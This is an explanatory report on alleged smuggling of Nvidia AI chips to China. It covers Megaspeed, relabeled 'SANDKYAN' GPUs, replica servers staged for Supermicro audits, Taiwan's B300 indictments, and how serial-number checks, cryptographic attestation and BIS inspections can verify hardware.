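Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how difficult this can be. McGuire used it as an example in his December 2026 commentary on testimony by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* traces the company to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing firm with ties to state-backed investors. In 2023, 7Road split off its overseas operation in Singapore and renamed it Megaspeed.

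The split matters legally because the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad took effect that November. A seller would have wanted to know exactly when the ownership changed, who the new owners were and whether 7Road kept any control.

According to Tom's Hardware, the new company, Megaspeed, committed in 2024 to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia GPUs over the following year, although its leader, Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang), was little known in the industry. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. The news site Crypto News Navigator, citing Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, reports that the company imported at least $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware between its launch and November 2025, including 136,000 GPUs.

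Megaspeed allegedly made the chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of the New York Times investigation. Renting the chips out from Malaysia would generally have been lawful, but re-exporting them without a license would have been a crime. There is less public evidence for the re-export accusation. Critics mostly point to the amount of hardware Megaspeed imported, which Tom's Hardware reports was more than its declared data-center capacity seemed to account for.

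Megaspeed calls itself a "premier business partner of Nvidia". Nvidia has defended the company, saying that it found no evidence of diversion, that Megaspeed's owners and operations are all outside China, that it has no Chinese shareholders, and that its services were permitted cloud activity. Megaspeed does rent capacity to Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites, so at least some of the business it claims is real.

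Nvidia's reply addresses both legal questions, ownership and location, but Nvidia also earned billions from the sales. A shareholder list also doesn't establish who controls a company. The New York Times found that Megaspeed's current director, though Singaporean, was based in Shanghai. That is a reason to ask more questions, but it does not make Megaspeed a Chinese company under the export rules, which are based on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters.

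CryptoRank, citing CNBC, reported in October 2025 that Singapore police were investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of domestic law and that the US Commerce Department was examining whether the company had evaded export controls. These investigations are not charges, and the public record does not establish that Megaspeed was a front company.

### What a reviewer could see on paper

Documents alone would have given a compliance reviewer reason to question both buyers. Megaspeed would have raised concerns immediately because it was founded in 2023, after the controls began, and had emerged from a Chinese company. Company-1's growth was also a warning sign, and Supermicro's team evidently treated it as one. The reviewer could then compare each buyer's finances with its orders. A young company needs outside money to buy billions of dollars' worth of servers, and its bank statements,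 loan agreements and customer contracts should show who provided it.

The most useful comparison is probably between the power the ordered servers would need and the power the buyer's data centers can supply. Installed eight to a server, Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs would fill 17,000 servers and draw around 170 megawatts before cooling. It is difficult to hide a data center that large or to pretend that a small one can supply that much power. If Company-1 was OBON, a reviewer could have compared a small data center in Bangkok with orders that would eventually need about 80 megawatts.

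Honest cloud companies can look much like front companies. CoreWeave, an American company that began by mining cryptocurrency, had revenue of about $16 million in 2022 and $1.9 billion in 2024. A reviewer who distrusted every small company with sudden, huge orders would have held up one of the most successful businesses of the AI boom. Siam AI was four months old when OBON announced its data center, and it later became Nvidia's first official cloud partner in Thailand. Companies like these borrow heavily and often have a short record.

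Cloud companies also tend to buy chips before they have somewhere to put them. Nvidia's newest products can be scarce, and a company that waits until its building is finished may lose its place in the queue. A growing cloud company may therefore own far more chips than its data centers can run. Megaspeed's missing capacity could mean that servers went to China, but the servers could also have been in storage or in buildings the company had not yet declared.

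These explanations become easier to tell apart over time. Servers stored until a building is ready should eventually start using electricity, and a company renting servers out should have paying customers. If a buyer took delivery of a thousand servers a year ago and its power bills have hardly changed, construction delays become a less plausible explanation. The servers may be long gone by then, but the seller can still refuse the next order.

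A company's age and size are therefore good reasons to ask for more evidence, but not to reject it as a buyer. A reviewer can get more reliable evidence by calling the data center and the power company, whose staff usually have nothing to gain from the sale, unlike Company-1 and the managers who allegedly vouched for it.

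## Serial-number labels, unmarked boxes and false product names

A data center can confirm that it has space for a buyer's servers, but that does not show that the servers arrived. Someone has to look at the machines to find out, and people usually tell servers apart by their serial numbers.

### What a serial number is for

Each server has its own serial number. The maker's sales record lists that number with the model, the parts inside and the buyer. Makers mostly use these records for repairs. When a customer reports a broken fan, the maker can look up which fan the server has and whether the warranty still covers it.

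The same record helps with export control in two ways. An inspector at a buyer's site can check each server's serial number against the maker's list. A count alone wouldn't show whether the 32 servers in a room are the 32 that the maker sold. If a server turns up in Shenzhen, the maker can also look up its number and find out who bought it.

Both uses depend on the right sticker being on the right machine. Anyone who handles the server can read the number, and the sticker has no connection to the electronics underneath. An inspector who reads the sticker and concludes that the server is there is therefore assuming that nobody has moved or copied the sticker.

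The public cases involve three different kinds of label tampering, each of which misleads different people. News reports often call any of them "relabeling" or "removing serial numbers."

| Act | Example | What it is meant to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Removing identification from real goods | Supermicro servers repacked in unmarked boxes | People who handle the goods do not recognize them |
| Giving real goods a false name | Nvidia boards sold as "SANDKYAN" adapters | Customs officers take them for goods that need no license |
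| Putting serial-number labels on replicas | The hair-dryer episode | Inspectors believe that missing goods are still there |

An officer who opens a box of real servers can find and seize the chips, even if smugglers have removed the labels or used a false product name. Labeled replicas take the place of servers that are already gone, so an officer who recognizes them as fakes gains evidence of a crime but recovers no chips.

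### Unmarked boxes

Company-1 allegedly consulted the defendants when it had a logistics company repack the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. According to the Justice Department, the boxes were meant to conceal the servers.

A server maker's box usually shows the brand, model and serial number. A freight handler or customs officer who knows the brand has reason to wonder whether the machine inside needs a license. A plain box removes that reason. It doesn't stop an officer from looking inside, but it can often work because customs officers open only a small share of the boxes that cross a border.

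The unmarked boxes allegedly used to ship the real servers would not have worked for the replicas, because Supermicro's auditors and US officials expected to find Supermicro servers in Supermicro packaging. Prosecutors say the replicas appeared in that packaging.

The Justice Department's account does not cover what happened to the stickers on the real machines. If they stayed on, anyone who found one of the servers in China could read its serial number, and Supermicro could trace it to Company-1. If someone peeled them off during the repacking, the smugglers would have had genuine stickers to reuse, which could help explain what the two men in the warehouse were doing with a hair dryer several months later.

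### Operation Gatekeeper

Federal investigators in Operation Gatekeeper, which became public in December 2025, alleged that smugglers gave the chips themselves a false name. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the investigation in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, and two BIS special agents gave far more detail in sworn affidavits. O'Neill (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, described the case against Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, described the case against Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT services company in Virginia. Like an indictment, such an affidavit has to show only probable cause.

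The network allegedly got its chips through straw purchasers, who buy goods in their own name for a hidden customer. They told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States, or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand where the sale would not need a license. Agents later found an invoice for 100 H200s on a pallet in New Jersey. It listed an Australian company as the buyer and Australia as the destination.

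**Changing the labels.** The chips went to several American warehouses. Gong allegedly sent workers there, supposedly to test and inspect the goods. The network called them "engineers", and their group chat had a name that translates as "stick labels in warehouses".

On 29 April 2025 a member of the chat asked for measurements of a GPU so that new labels would cover the barcode and the Nvidia trademark. That evening another member reported the crew had finished all 60 units. O'Neill believed the units were baseboards, which hold up to eight GPUs each. If so, the crew may have disguised as many as 480 GPUs in one job.

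An undercover agent visited a warehouse in Secaucus, New Jersey, on 12 May and stayed for about an hour. Two workers were covering Nvidia's labels with ones that read "SANDKYAN", a brand O'Neill could not find online. The agent said he had thought they were there to test the products. One worker replied that the products had no problems and that the new labels were for "export purposes". He did not want to discuss the export problem.

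When agents came back the next day, the boxes had new labels too. These described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan and carried new serial numbers and QR codes. Someone had also taped over the anti-tampering tape. An invented serial number can't be matched to a sales record, because neither Nvidia nor the seller has any entry for it.

The new labels matched the export filings. Between 12 March and at least 13 May 2025, a New York shipping company declared exports of "adapter groups", "adapter modules" and "adapter boards". It stated that the goods needed no license and left the export classification blank. The destination was an air freight facility near Toronto's airport, but the company's employees told agents that someone in Hong Kong was directing the shipments.

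The bill of lading for one March shipment of three pallets openly named a Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient. The invoice listed 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group", which agents believe were Nvidia GPUs. Listing the chips as adapters reduced the need to hide where they were going. In the Supermicro case, by contrast, the papers allegedly gave the right product but the wrong end user.

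This method targeted customs officers and anyone who screens export filings. A filing that lists adapters with no classification gives a screener little reason to pick out the shipment. An officer who opened a box would have found circuit boards with labels that matched the papers, and would have had to recognize an Nvidia baseboard to see that anything was wrong.

The invented names would not have stood up to much research, however. The company listed as the exporter gave a Colorado address that turned out to be a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. Agents found no valid bank account or business activity for it. The network also seems to have been inconsistent about where the adapters were made. A label text posted in the group chat on 8 May had "Made in China", while the boxes that agents saw five days later had "Made in Taiwan". But the shipments had been going out for two months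 by then, and agents came to this warehouse because they had received information about the pallets.

### What the false labels hid, and from whom

Agents took the goods away on 13 May. The owners did not realize that the government had them and thought the undercover agent had stolen them. According to Fox, one of the alleged conspirators offered the agent $1 million to return them, provided inspectors could check the goods before payment.

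Yuan allegedly helped arrange six inspectors, at least four of whom worked for his company. On 27 May they opened each box and counted the contents. The disguise had made the goods harder for their own buyers to check, so the inspectors needed the network's written instructions, which identified the real products and included photographs of Nvidia's labels and of baseboards with SANDKYAN labels. The $1 million arrived in a bank account that the government had set up. Three trucks came for the goods the next morning, and BIS agents openly detained everything in the warehouse.

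The changed labels also kept BIS agents from identifying some of the hardware they detained. Their inventory included 91 H200 baseboards, 20 A100 baseboards, 31 Supermicro servers, 14 boxes of H200 units, and 23 Nvidia baseboards whose part and model they could not determine. Those 23 were about one in six of the detained baseboards, even though the agents already knew that the labels were false. A customs officer with a few minutes and no reason for suspicion would have had much less chance of identifying the hardware.

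In another shipment, an alleged conspirator told one of Yuan's employees to replace the Nvidia labels on some GPUs with fake ones. The employee, who later cooperated with investigators, told them that Yuan was worried the fake labels would look suspicious. He removed the Nvidia labels and did not replace them. Those GPUs eventually left the United States, according to Fox.

Yuan's alleged worry was reasonable. A GPU without a label may make people ask what it is, but a made-up brand is a false statement that an investigator can check and use as evidence. Shippers still have to describe unlabeled goods on export papers, so an unlabeled GPU usually needs a false description somewhere else.

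### The $160 million, and what each defendant has admitted

The third man in the case, Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, as did his company, Hao Global. The U.S. Department of Justice says that between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to help pay for the scheme.

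The Wire China gave $160 million as the value of what the smuggling ring as a whole had exported or tried to export, though the figure is sometimes taken for the value of the relabeled chips. Fox estimated that the goods in the New Jersey warehouse were worth about $30.3 million. Nobody has published a value for the shipments that the workers relabeled before agents arrived.

The two operations overlapped somewhat. Both affidavits describe a Houston company that bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs from one American seller and received at least $1.5 million directly from the Hong Kong logistics company. They do not name the Houston company, but the dates and products match Hsu's case. Some of its GPUs went to a New York warehouse run by the same firm that later stored the SANDKYAN goods.

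The Justice Department was also inconsistent about what it had seized. The subheading of its announcement lists "more than $50 million in advanced GPUs", but the text lists over $50 million in "Nvidia technologies and cash". The second version fits better with a warehouse haul of about $30 million.

| Defendant | Charge | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu | Smuggling and unlawful export | Pleaded guilty; the court set sentencing for 18 February 2026 |
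| Hao Global, his company | Smuggling and unlawful export | Pleaded guilty |
| Fanyue Gong | Conspiring to smuggle goods from the United States | Pleaded not guilty |
| Benlin Yuan | Conspiring to violate export control law | Pleaded not guilty |

Covering Katy News, a local Texas outlet, reported that Hsu also agreed to cooperate with the authorities, which could shorten his sentence. When The Wire China covered the case, Gong and Yuan were facing a jury trial in Houston.

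Hsu's plea establishes that smugglers sent Nvidia chips out of the United States under false papers. The SANDKYAN labels remain an allegation, since the Justice Department attributes them to the complaint against Gong, but the evidence for them is fairly strong. An undercover agent watched the work, the group chat contains photographs of it, and one worker told investigators he had done four or five such jobs for Gong. What Gong knew and intended is for the jury to decide.

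### The hair dryer

In the Supermicro case, Sun and Broker-1 are accused of using a hair dryer to prepare replica servers before the December 2025 inspection. The Justice Department alleges that they put serial-number labels on both the replicas and their boxes. Labeling the replicas makes sense if the two men expected someone to open a box and compare the numbers.

Several news reports claimed more than the prosecutors did. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters wrote in March 2026 that the accused had taken labels and serial numbers off the real machines and put them on dummies. Tom's Hardware also described workers moving stickers from genuine servers to replicas, and cited a social media post in which the analyst Max Weinbach interpreted the surveillance pictures that way. Fortune (2026) stayed closer to the official wording, reporting that the two men removed and reapplied stickers on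 the replicas' boxes.

The Reuters version is hard to reconcile with the dates if it means the stickers came straight off the real machines that day. Prosecutors say the servers the officials had come to see were already in China, so nobody could have peeled stickers off them in a Southeast Asian warehouse in December.

The stickers could still have been originals that someone saved when the logistics company repacked the servers. They might also have been copies.

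Alternatively, the two men may have been moving stickers among the replicas. Replicas left over from Supermicro's August audit may still have had their old labels, and those serial numbers would have been wrong if the Commerce Department was coming to check a different set of purchases. That would explain why the men were removing stickers from fakes as well as attaching them, though prosecutors have not said so publicly.

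The hair dryer is weak evidence that the people removing the stickers wanted to reuse them. Heat softens the glue, so a sticker is more likely to come off in one piece. Anyone who had fresh copies would have less reason to take such care, unless they only wanted a clean surface.

Constantin reproduces the two surveillance stills, each showing a man working beside large cardboard boxes. If the identifications are right, the stills place Sun and Broker-1 in the warehouse with the boxes, but they cannot show where a sticker had been before. The full recordings may show more. Prosecutors could also compare the numbers on the replicas with Supermicro's sales records. A match would show that the numbers were genuine, but not whether a sticker was an original or a good copy.

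The difference would hardly have mattered for the inspection, because an inspector with a list from Supermicro would see the expected number in either case.

### Printed and electronic identity

A server also stores identifying data in its electronics. Its main circuit board has a management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians monitor and restart the server remotely. The controller runs whenever the server has power, even when the main processors are off, and stores data including the machine's model and serial number. Each data-center GPU also stores its own serial number, which Nvidia's standard monitoring software can display.

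Moving a sticker does not change the serial number stored in a server's controller, so if someone put the label from one working server on another, the two numbers would no longer match. A replica without working electronics would have no stored number to read. The SANDKYAN labels had the same weakness. The affidavits describe changes to stickers, boxes and papers, so software should still have identified the GPUs as Nvidia products once someone switched them on.

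That can be slow. The 23 baseboards that BIS could not identify had no processors or power supplies, so an agent would have had to install each one in a compatible server to read it.

A stored serial number comes from the machine itself, so the person reading it has no independent proof that it is correct. A mismatch can also have an innocent explanation. For example, the controller may hold a different number from the one on the case if a repair shop has replaced the main board.

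Nvidia built a stronger form of identity into the H100 and later data-center GPUs, including the H200 and B200. It is part of confidential computing, a feature for customers who run sensitive work on rented machines. A hospital may want proof that someone else's GPU is genuine before sending patient records to it.

The proof relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. Nvidia puts a secret key in each chip at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key. To test the chip, a customer's software sends it a random number. The chip uses its secret key to produce a signature, a piece of data that depends on both the key and that number. The software checks the signature with the public key and uses the certificate to check that the key belongs to an Nvidia chip.

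Anyone who has read a serial number can repeat it, but an old signature won't pass the next test, which uses a different random number. Only a device that holds the secret key can answer correctly, and Nvidia designed the chip to keep that key inside.

### One server under four tests

Suppose an auditor visits a Malaysian warehouse to check one boxed server. The maker's record gives the server's serial number and lists its eight H200s and the electronic identity of each. The serial number on the box's label matches the record. The box could hold the server the maker sold, an empty replica, or another working server of the same model with the original's label on it.

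**Reading the label** takes a few seconds and would expose a careless fraud, such as a missing number or the same number on two boxes. Here the number matches, so the auditor learns only that the box has a correct label, and all three possibilities remain.

An auditor who opens the case should see eight large GPU modules under their heat sinks, along with processors, memory, fans and power supplies. An empty replica fails this check. But a visual check does not show that the parts work, and H100 and H200 modules look much alike. The auditor also cannot tell this server from another of the same model.

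With the server powered on, the auditor can read the serial number stored in the management controller, along with each GPU's model and serial number. If this is a different server, those numbers should differ from the label and the maker's list. If they all match, the auditor has good evidence that this is the machine the maker sold, provided the stored data is accurate.

This test needs more preparation because an ordinary storage room may not supply enough power for a full workload. Reading the controller takes far less power, since the controller can run while the rest of the server is off. The GPUs must be on to report anything, but they can be nearly idle.

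The auditor's software checks the chips' identities without relying on a label or a stored serial number. It sends each of the eight GPUs a random number to sign, then checks the signatures. Valid signatures show that eight genuine Nvidia chips are responding and that they are the ones on the maker's list.

| Test | Empty replica | Another server of the same model | The server that was sold |
|---|---|---|---|
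| Read the label | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Open the case | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Power it on | Fails | Fails if the stored numbers are accurate | Passes |
| Ask for signed identities | Fails | Fails if the maker recorded each chip's identity | Passes |

The signed answers identify the chips but not their location. The auditor knows the chips are in the warehouse from being there and connecting directly to the machine. Confirming this from another country would take some form of location verification. The test also does not show who will use the server or whether it will still be there the following week.

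The test also depends on Supermicro recording which Nvidia chips went into each machine before it ships. Without that list, the auditor could prove that the machine held eight genuine H200s, but would have to rely on the stored serial numbers to show that they were the eight this customer had bought.

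## Dummy servers and the seller's own audits

Prosecutors say that the servers awaiting Supermicro's auditors in August 2025 were dummy servers, non-working physical replicas of real ones that had already gone to China. An auditor who only counted boxes and read labels would not have noticed, but switching on a single machine would probably have exposed the deception.

### Thousands of replicas

The Justice Department says the defendants staged "thousands" of dummies at the places where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases. Gerut, whose March article for Fortune gives the most detail from the indictment, writes that Sun and Chang staged hundreds for the August audit. She also reports that Sun texted Liaw a count of 2,107 units in three warehouses. The figures may cover different things. For example, "hundreds" could refer to one warehouse, or some of the 2,107 units could have been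 real servers that had not left yet.

At $300,000 each, 2,107 real servers would have cost about $630 million. That is a quarter of what Company-1 bought from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, so either the auditors were checking only part of the purchases or Company-1 had accounted for the rest another way, perhaps by saying those servers were already running in a data center. The 2,107 count is somewhat higher than the roughly 1,700 machines that allegedly went to China that spring. The auditors may have come to see those recent orders, but prosecutors have not said so publicly.

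According to Gerut, Sun said staging the three warehouses would take about 100 people, along with forklift operators, meals and a 20-person shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. Most of the crew could have done the work without knowing its purpose, since moving server boxes is an ordinary warehouse job. But an operation of this size leaves hotel bills and dozens of possible witnesses.

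The Justice Department published photographs that it says show some of the August replicas in a warehouse rented by Company-1. They are separate from the surveillance stills of the two men with the hair dryer. The photographs can show how convincing the replicas looked, but prosecutors will probably need some of the replicas or a witness who handled them to prove at trial that the machines did not work. Sun could be that witness, though he has not publicly admitted staging anything.

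Prosecutors have not said publicly who made the replicas or what was inside them. "Non-working" could mean an empty metal case or a machine that looks complete but has dead parts. An auditor could detect an empty case by opening it, but might have to try to turn on a machine with dead parts.

The replicas' cost is also unknown, but it would hardly have mattered. At $1,000 each, all 2,107 would have cost about $2.1 million, or a third of one percent of the price of the real servers.

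### The "friendly" auditor of 2024

The "friendly" auditor whom Chang allegedly arranged worked for Supermicro and carried out its first audit of Company-1, in late 2024, according to Gerut.

The August 2025 audit was supposed to be more rigorous, and the public accounts mention replicas only from then on. A cooperative inspector may have been enough to pass the first audit. If so, the smugglers turned to replicas because Supermicro's compliance team had made the audit harder to pass.

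Prosecutors also say Chang and Company-1's executives managed access during audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Any buyer has some control over access, because an auditor visiting a foreign warehouse needs someone to unlock the building, say which aisles hold the goods and bring boxes down from the racks. The buyer usually also has to agree to a date, which gives it time to prepare. A manager at the seller who was helping the buyer could also tell it what the auditors planned to check.

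The first audit came at a bad time for Supermicro. Its outside accounting firm, Ernst & Young, resigned in October 2024, the Justice Department was looking into its accounts, and the company risked losing its Nasdaq listing. Those problems may have distracted Supermicro from one customer in Southeast Asia, but no public evidence shows that they affected the audit.

### August 2025

With the replicas in place, Sun allegedly sent photographs and videos of them to a compliance auditor. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* quotes the indictment as saying the auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1. Scannell describes this person as one of the auditors, which suggests that Supermicro sent at least one other. Neither she nor Gerut reports what any other auditor did, so it is unclear whether anyone from Supermicro walked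 through all three warehouses.

Photographs from the company under audit are weak evidence. Whoever takes them chooses what to show, and a picture of stacked boxes doesn't establish where the boxes are or what they contain. By accepting the pictures, the auditor would have relied on evidence supplied by the buyer, much like the allegedly false leases, instead of a physical inspection.

An auditor on site would not have needed to test every server. If all 2,107 were replicas, testing one would have been enough. If only one in ten was a replica, a random sample of ten would include at least one about 65% of the time, and a sample of thirty about 96% of the time. This works only if the auditor picks the servers, because a buyer who picks them can choose only real ones.

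Sun texted Liaw afterward that the audit had gone smoothly, and Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" Liaw was placing new orders within days, according to Gerut's account of the indictment. The exchange shows that he was following the audit, but not that he knew what was in the boxes, since an honest sales executive would also be pleased that a very large customer had passed. Sun's remarks about needing 100 people and forklifts are harder to explain if the audit was honest, because a company that is already storing its servers doesn't need a large crew to set them up for a visitor. Gerut does not say who received those remarks. If Liaw did, they would be much stronger evidence against him than his reply.

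### Was the auditor fooled?

According to the Justice Department's press release, the defendants deceived a compliance team with replicas. But if the more detailed account of the August audit is right, at least one auditor accepted hospitality and pictures in place of an inspection. That auditor may have believed the pictures, but gave up the best chance to verify them.

It is less clear whether the 2024 auditor did anything wrong. "Friendly" could mean that the auditor had agreed to help, or just that Chang expected an easy inspection. Prosecutors have not charged either auditor in this case, and the published accounts do not establish whether they were the same person.

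The staging suggests that someone at Supermicro still had to be convinced, since a crew of 100 would have been unnecessary if everyone who would read the audit report had been part of the scheme. The most likely targets were other members of the compliance team, who would see the pictures and the count of 2,107 and decide whether Company-1 could keep buying. The entertainment suggests that the organizers wanted to keep at least some auditors away from the replicas.

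The difference matters legally because US export regulations let the government infer that a person knew the facts if they deliberately avoided learning them. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro of doing this.

### The 130 servers in Taiwan

Taiwanese prosecutors have described a simpler way to get past a site check. On 24 August 2026, the prosecutors' office in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, announced indictments over Supermicro servers containing B300 chips, Nvidia's successor to the B200. It said 74 of the servers had reached China.

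The defendants include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan office, the chief executive of the distributor Albatron, and a project manager at Chief Telecom, which rents out data-center space, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). The Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang, is not the Supermicro manager in the New York case. News reports often count nine defendants. Eight are charged over the exports, as Liberty Times reported, and the ninth is charged in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from a distributor.

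The makers' controls were strict on paper. A buyer had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, document the end user and the intended use, and agree not to resell the servers. If a buyer ordered more than eight, sales staff and technicians from Nvidia and Supermicro had to inspect the site.

Prosecutors did not disclose how Flying Tiger Technology, a server seller, got onto the approved list. It then ordered 130 servers, supposedly for a Chief Telecom facility. At 10 kilowatts each, the servers would have needed 1.3 megawatts, and B300 machines draw more than 10 kilowatts. Prosecutors say the defendants knew the facility did not have enough electricity or bandwidth. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the facility also lacked rack space. The defendants allegedly hid this, and the Nvidia manager asked his company to approve the order, claiming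 that the required verification was complete. Supermicro then agreed to the sale.

| Route | Servers |
|---|---|
| To China through Indonesia | 50 |
| Directly to China | 16 |
| To China through Japan and Hong Kong | 8 |
| Seized in Taiwan | 56 |
| Total | 130 |

Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) describes the routes and quotes prosecutors calling the Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorized the chips' release. The head of Flying Tiger, who is still at large, allegedly received more than $21.2 million in illicit proceeds from the 74 servers, or about $286,000 per server.

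Company-1 allegedly needed replicas because auditors were going to look for machines it had already received. In Taiwan, the check came before delivery and was meant to establish whether the site could run the servers. An honest visitor could have found the shortage of power without inspecting any servers. If the allegations are true, the group mostly needed someone Nvidia trusted to report that the check had been done.

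There may also have been some staging. In *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查*, 葉 (2026) reported for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday that the group had faked both its documents and a machine room. 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* describes an invented lease and a false impression that a machine room was operating. The Associated Press mentions fake websites, but neither it nor Focus Taiwan reports any replica servers.

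Written confirmation from the data center is one of the better safeguards against front companies, but the charge against the Chief Telecom employee suggests that a smuggler who recruits someone there can obtain it. A seller that asked for electricity bills or sent its own engineer to inspect the power supply would still be harder to mislead.

The makers' checks do not seem to have uncovered the scheme. According to 三立新聞網, the investigation grew out of a drug case. *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026) reports that Taiwanese customs noticed something unusual about the last 56 servers and stopped them. Supermicro told the Associated Press that the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation with the authorities. Even if so, that does not show that the company detected the fraud itself.

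All eight export defendants face charges of breach of trust and forgery. Breach of trust generally means betraying someone whose affairs you are supposed to look after. The charge fits a case where employees misled their own companies, and to that extent it supports Supermicro's claim to be a victim. According to 何, prosecutors also said the indicted employees were fully aware of the two makers' strict internal controls on exports to China.

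### Supermicro's reply

On the day the New York charges became public, Supermicro, which is not a defendant, put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. The company said the alleged conduct violated its policies and called its compliance program "robust". The next day it named DeAnna Luna acting chief compliance officer. She had joined in 2024 as vice president for global trade and sanctions compliance.

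In April Supermicro's independent directors opened an investigation led by Scott Angel, a former Deloitte audit partner who had joined the board in 2025, and Tally Liu, who chairs the audit committee. The company said the directors had hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which brought in the consulting firm AlixPartners to examine the accounts.

The company published a one-page summary of the results on 20 August, four days before the indictments in Taiwan. Supermicro (2026) said the investigators had reviewed the transactions in the US indictment and a selection of sales to other customers who bought restricted products. The investigators found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme, and no reason to distrust the company's past financial statements.

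Some of the wording is narrow. "Current" excludes Liaw. The investigators also did not find that Supermicro had "directly sold" controlled products to "known" restricted parties or locations. That could be true even if every allegation is correct, because the alleged sales to buyers in China went through Company-1.

The summary's statement that compliance personnel "acted in good faith" is hard to reconcile with the allegation about the auditor who was being entertained. Perhaps the auditor came from a department where Supermicro disciplined employees, such as sales, and was only helping with the audit. The investigators may also have viewed the episode differently from the grand jury. Supermicro has not published enough to settle the matter.

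The company has not published the changes to its compliance program either. The board adopted all the investigators' recommendations, and the company says it has carried out some of them, with the independent directors overseeing the rest. Without the published changes, outsiders cannot tell whether a sales manager is still allowed to influence the choice of auditor, or whether auditors must now open boxes and switch servers on.

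Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, summed up the announcement as "nothing to see here". Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026) adds that the announcement did not mention Liaw by name, the grand jury subpoena or the events in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026) reported that in early July the company had denied that authorities raided its Taiwan office and said it was cooperating.

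Supermicro was slow to act on at least one earlier recommendation. In 2024, the internal review that followed Ernst & Young's resignation advised the company to replace its chief financial officer "immediately", but he was still in the job 20 months later. Mark Long had replaced him by October 2026, according to *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026). The recommendation concerned financial management, not exports, but the delay is a reason to ask for evidence that the new compliance measures are in place.

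### Can a seller police its own sales?

A seller has a conflict of interest because its compliance team is supposed to stop sales that the rest of the company wants to make. The more a suspicious customer buys, the more revenue the company loses by turning that customer away. Company-1 passed two audits and kept buying until BIS stepped in, which strongly supports doubts that a company can police itself.

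The compliance team put holds on shipments and ordered audits. If prosecutors are right, the audits forced the smugglers to fill three warehouses with replicas. Without audits, Company-1 could have sent the servers to China and left its warehouses empty. The preparations for the audits produced messages and photographs, some of which now support the criminal case.

But the team had to rely on an auditor whom Chang had allegedly chosen, and later on pictures from Sun, to settle its doubts about Company-1. Company-1's orders were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so Supermicro could easily have afforded an outside auditor with no connection to its sales staff, as BIS recommends. An outside auditor can also be careless or take a bribe, but it would have been harder for Chang to choose who did the audit.

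A second company's approval does not necessarily add an independent check. In the Taiwanese case, Nvidia allegedly relied on its manager's word and Supermicro relied on Nvidia's approval, so both approvals may have depended on one person's honesty.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly criticized Supermicro's compliance program before the Taiwanese indictments, according to 何. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia was tightening its own checks on AI servers. Nvidia's existing rule for orders of more than eight servers would probably have stopped the sale in Taiwan if a second employee had gone to the Chief Telecom site and asked how much power was available.

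## What a government inspection can and cannot establish

In December 2025 a US Commerce Department officer came to inspect the servers that Company-1 claimed to be storing. Sun and Broker-1 had allegedly relabeled replicas for the visit. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, the inspection was a post-shipment verification. BIS relies mainly on end-use checks of this kind to confirm that nobody has diverted exported goods.

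### How BIS carries out a check

BIS first has to choose a shipment from the millions that leave the United States each year. Export compliance specialists search shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers and destinations, and a supervisor approves their choices. They can choose shipments that left without a license, as Company-1's did. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes this process in detail.

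The specialist then tells the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming. The specialist also tries to get the paperwork for the sale from the American exporter, including the invoice, the purchase order and, if possible, technical specifications and pictures of the product.

US officials have no power to search a building in another country, so they need the company's cooperation and at least the tolerance of the host government. They schedule visits through US embassies. BIS adopted a policy in October 2022 to address delays. Kurland (2024), a senior BIS enforcement official, testified that in 2023 BIS put 31 parties in China on its Unverified List for failing to schedule checks in time. The list names foreign parties that BIS could not confirm were legitimate, who then face tighter restrictions and closer scrutiny.

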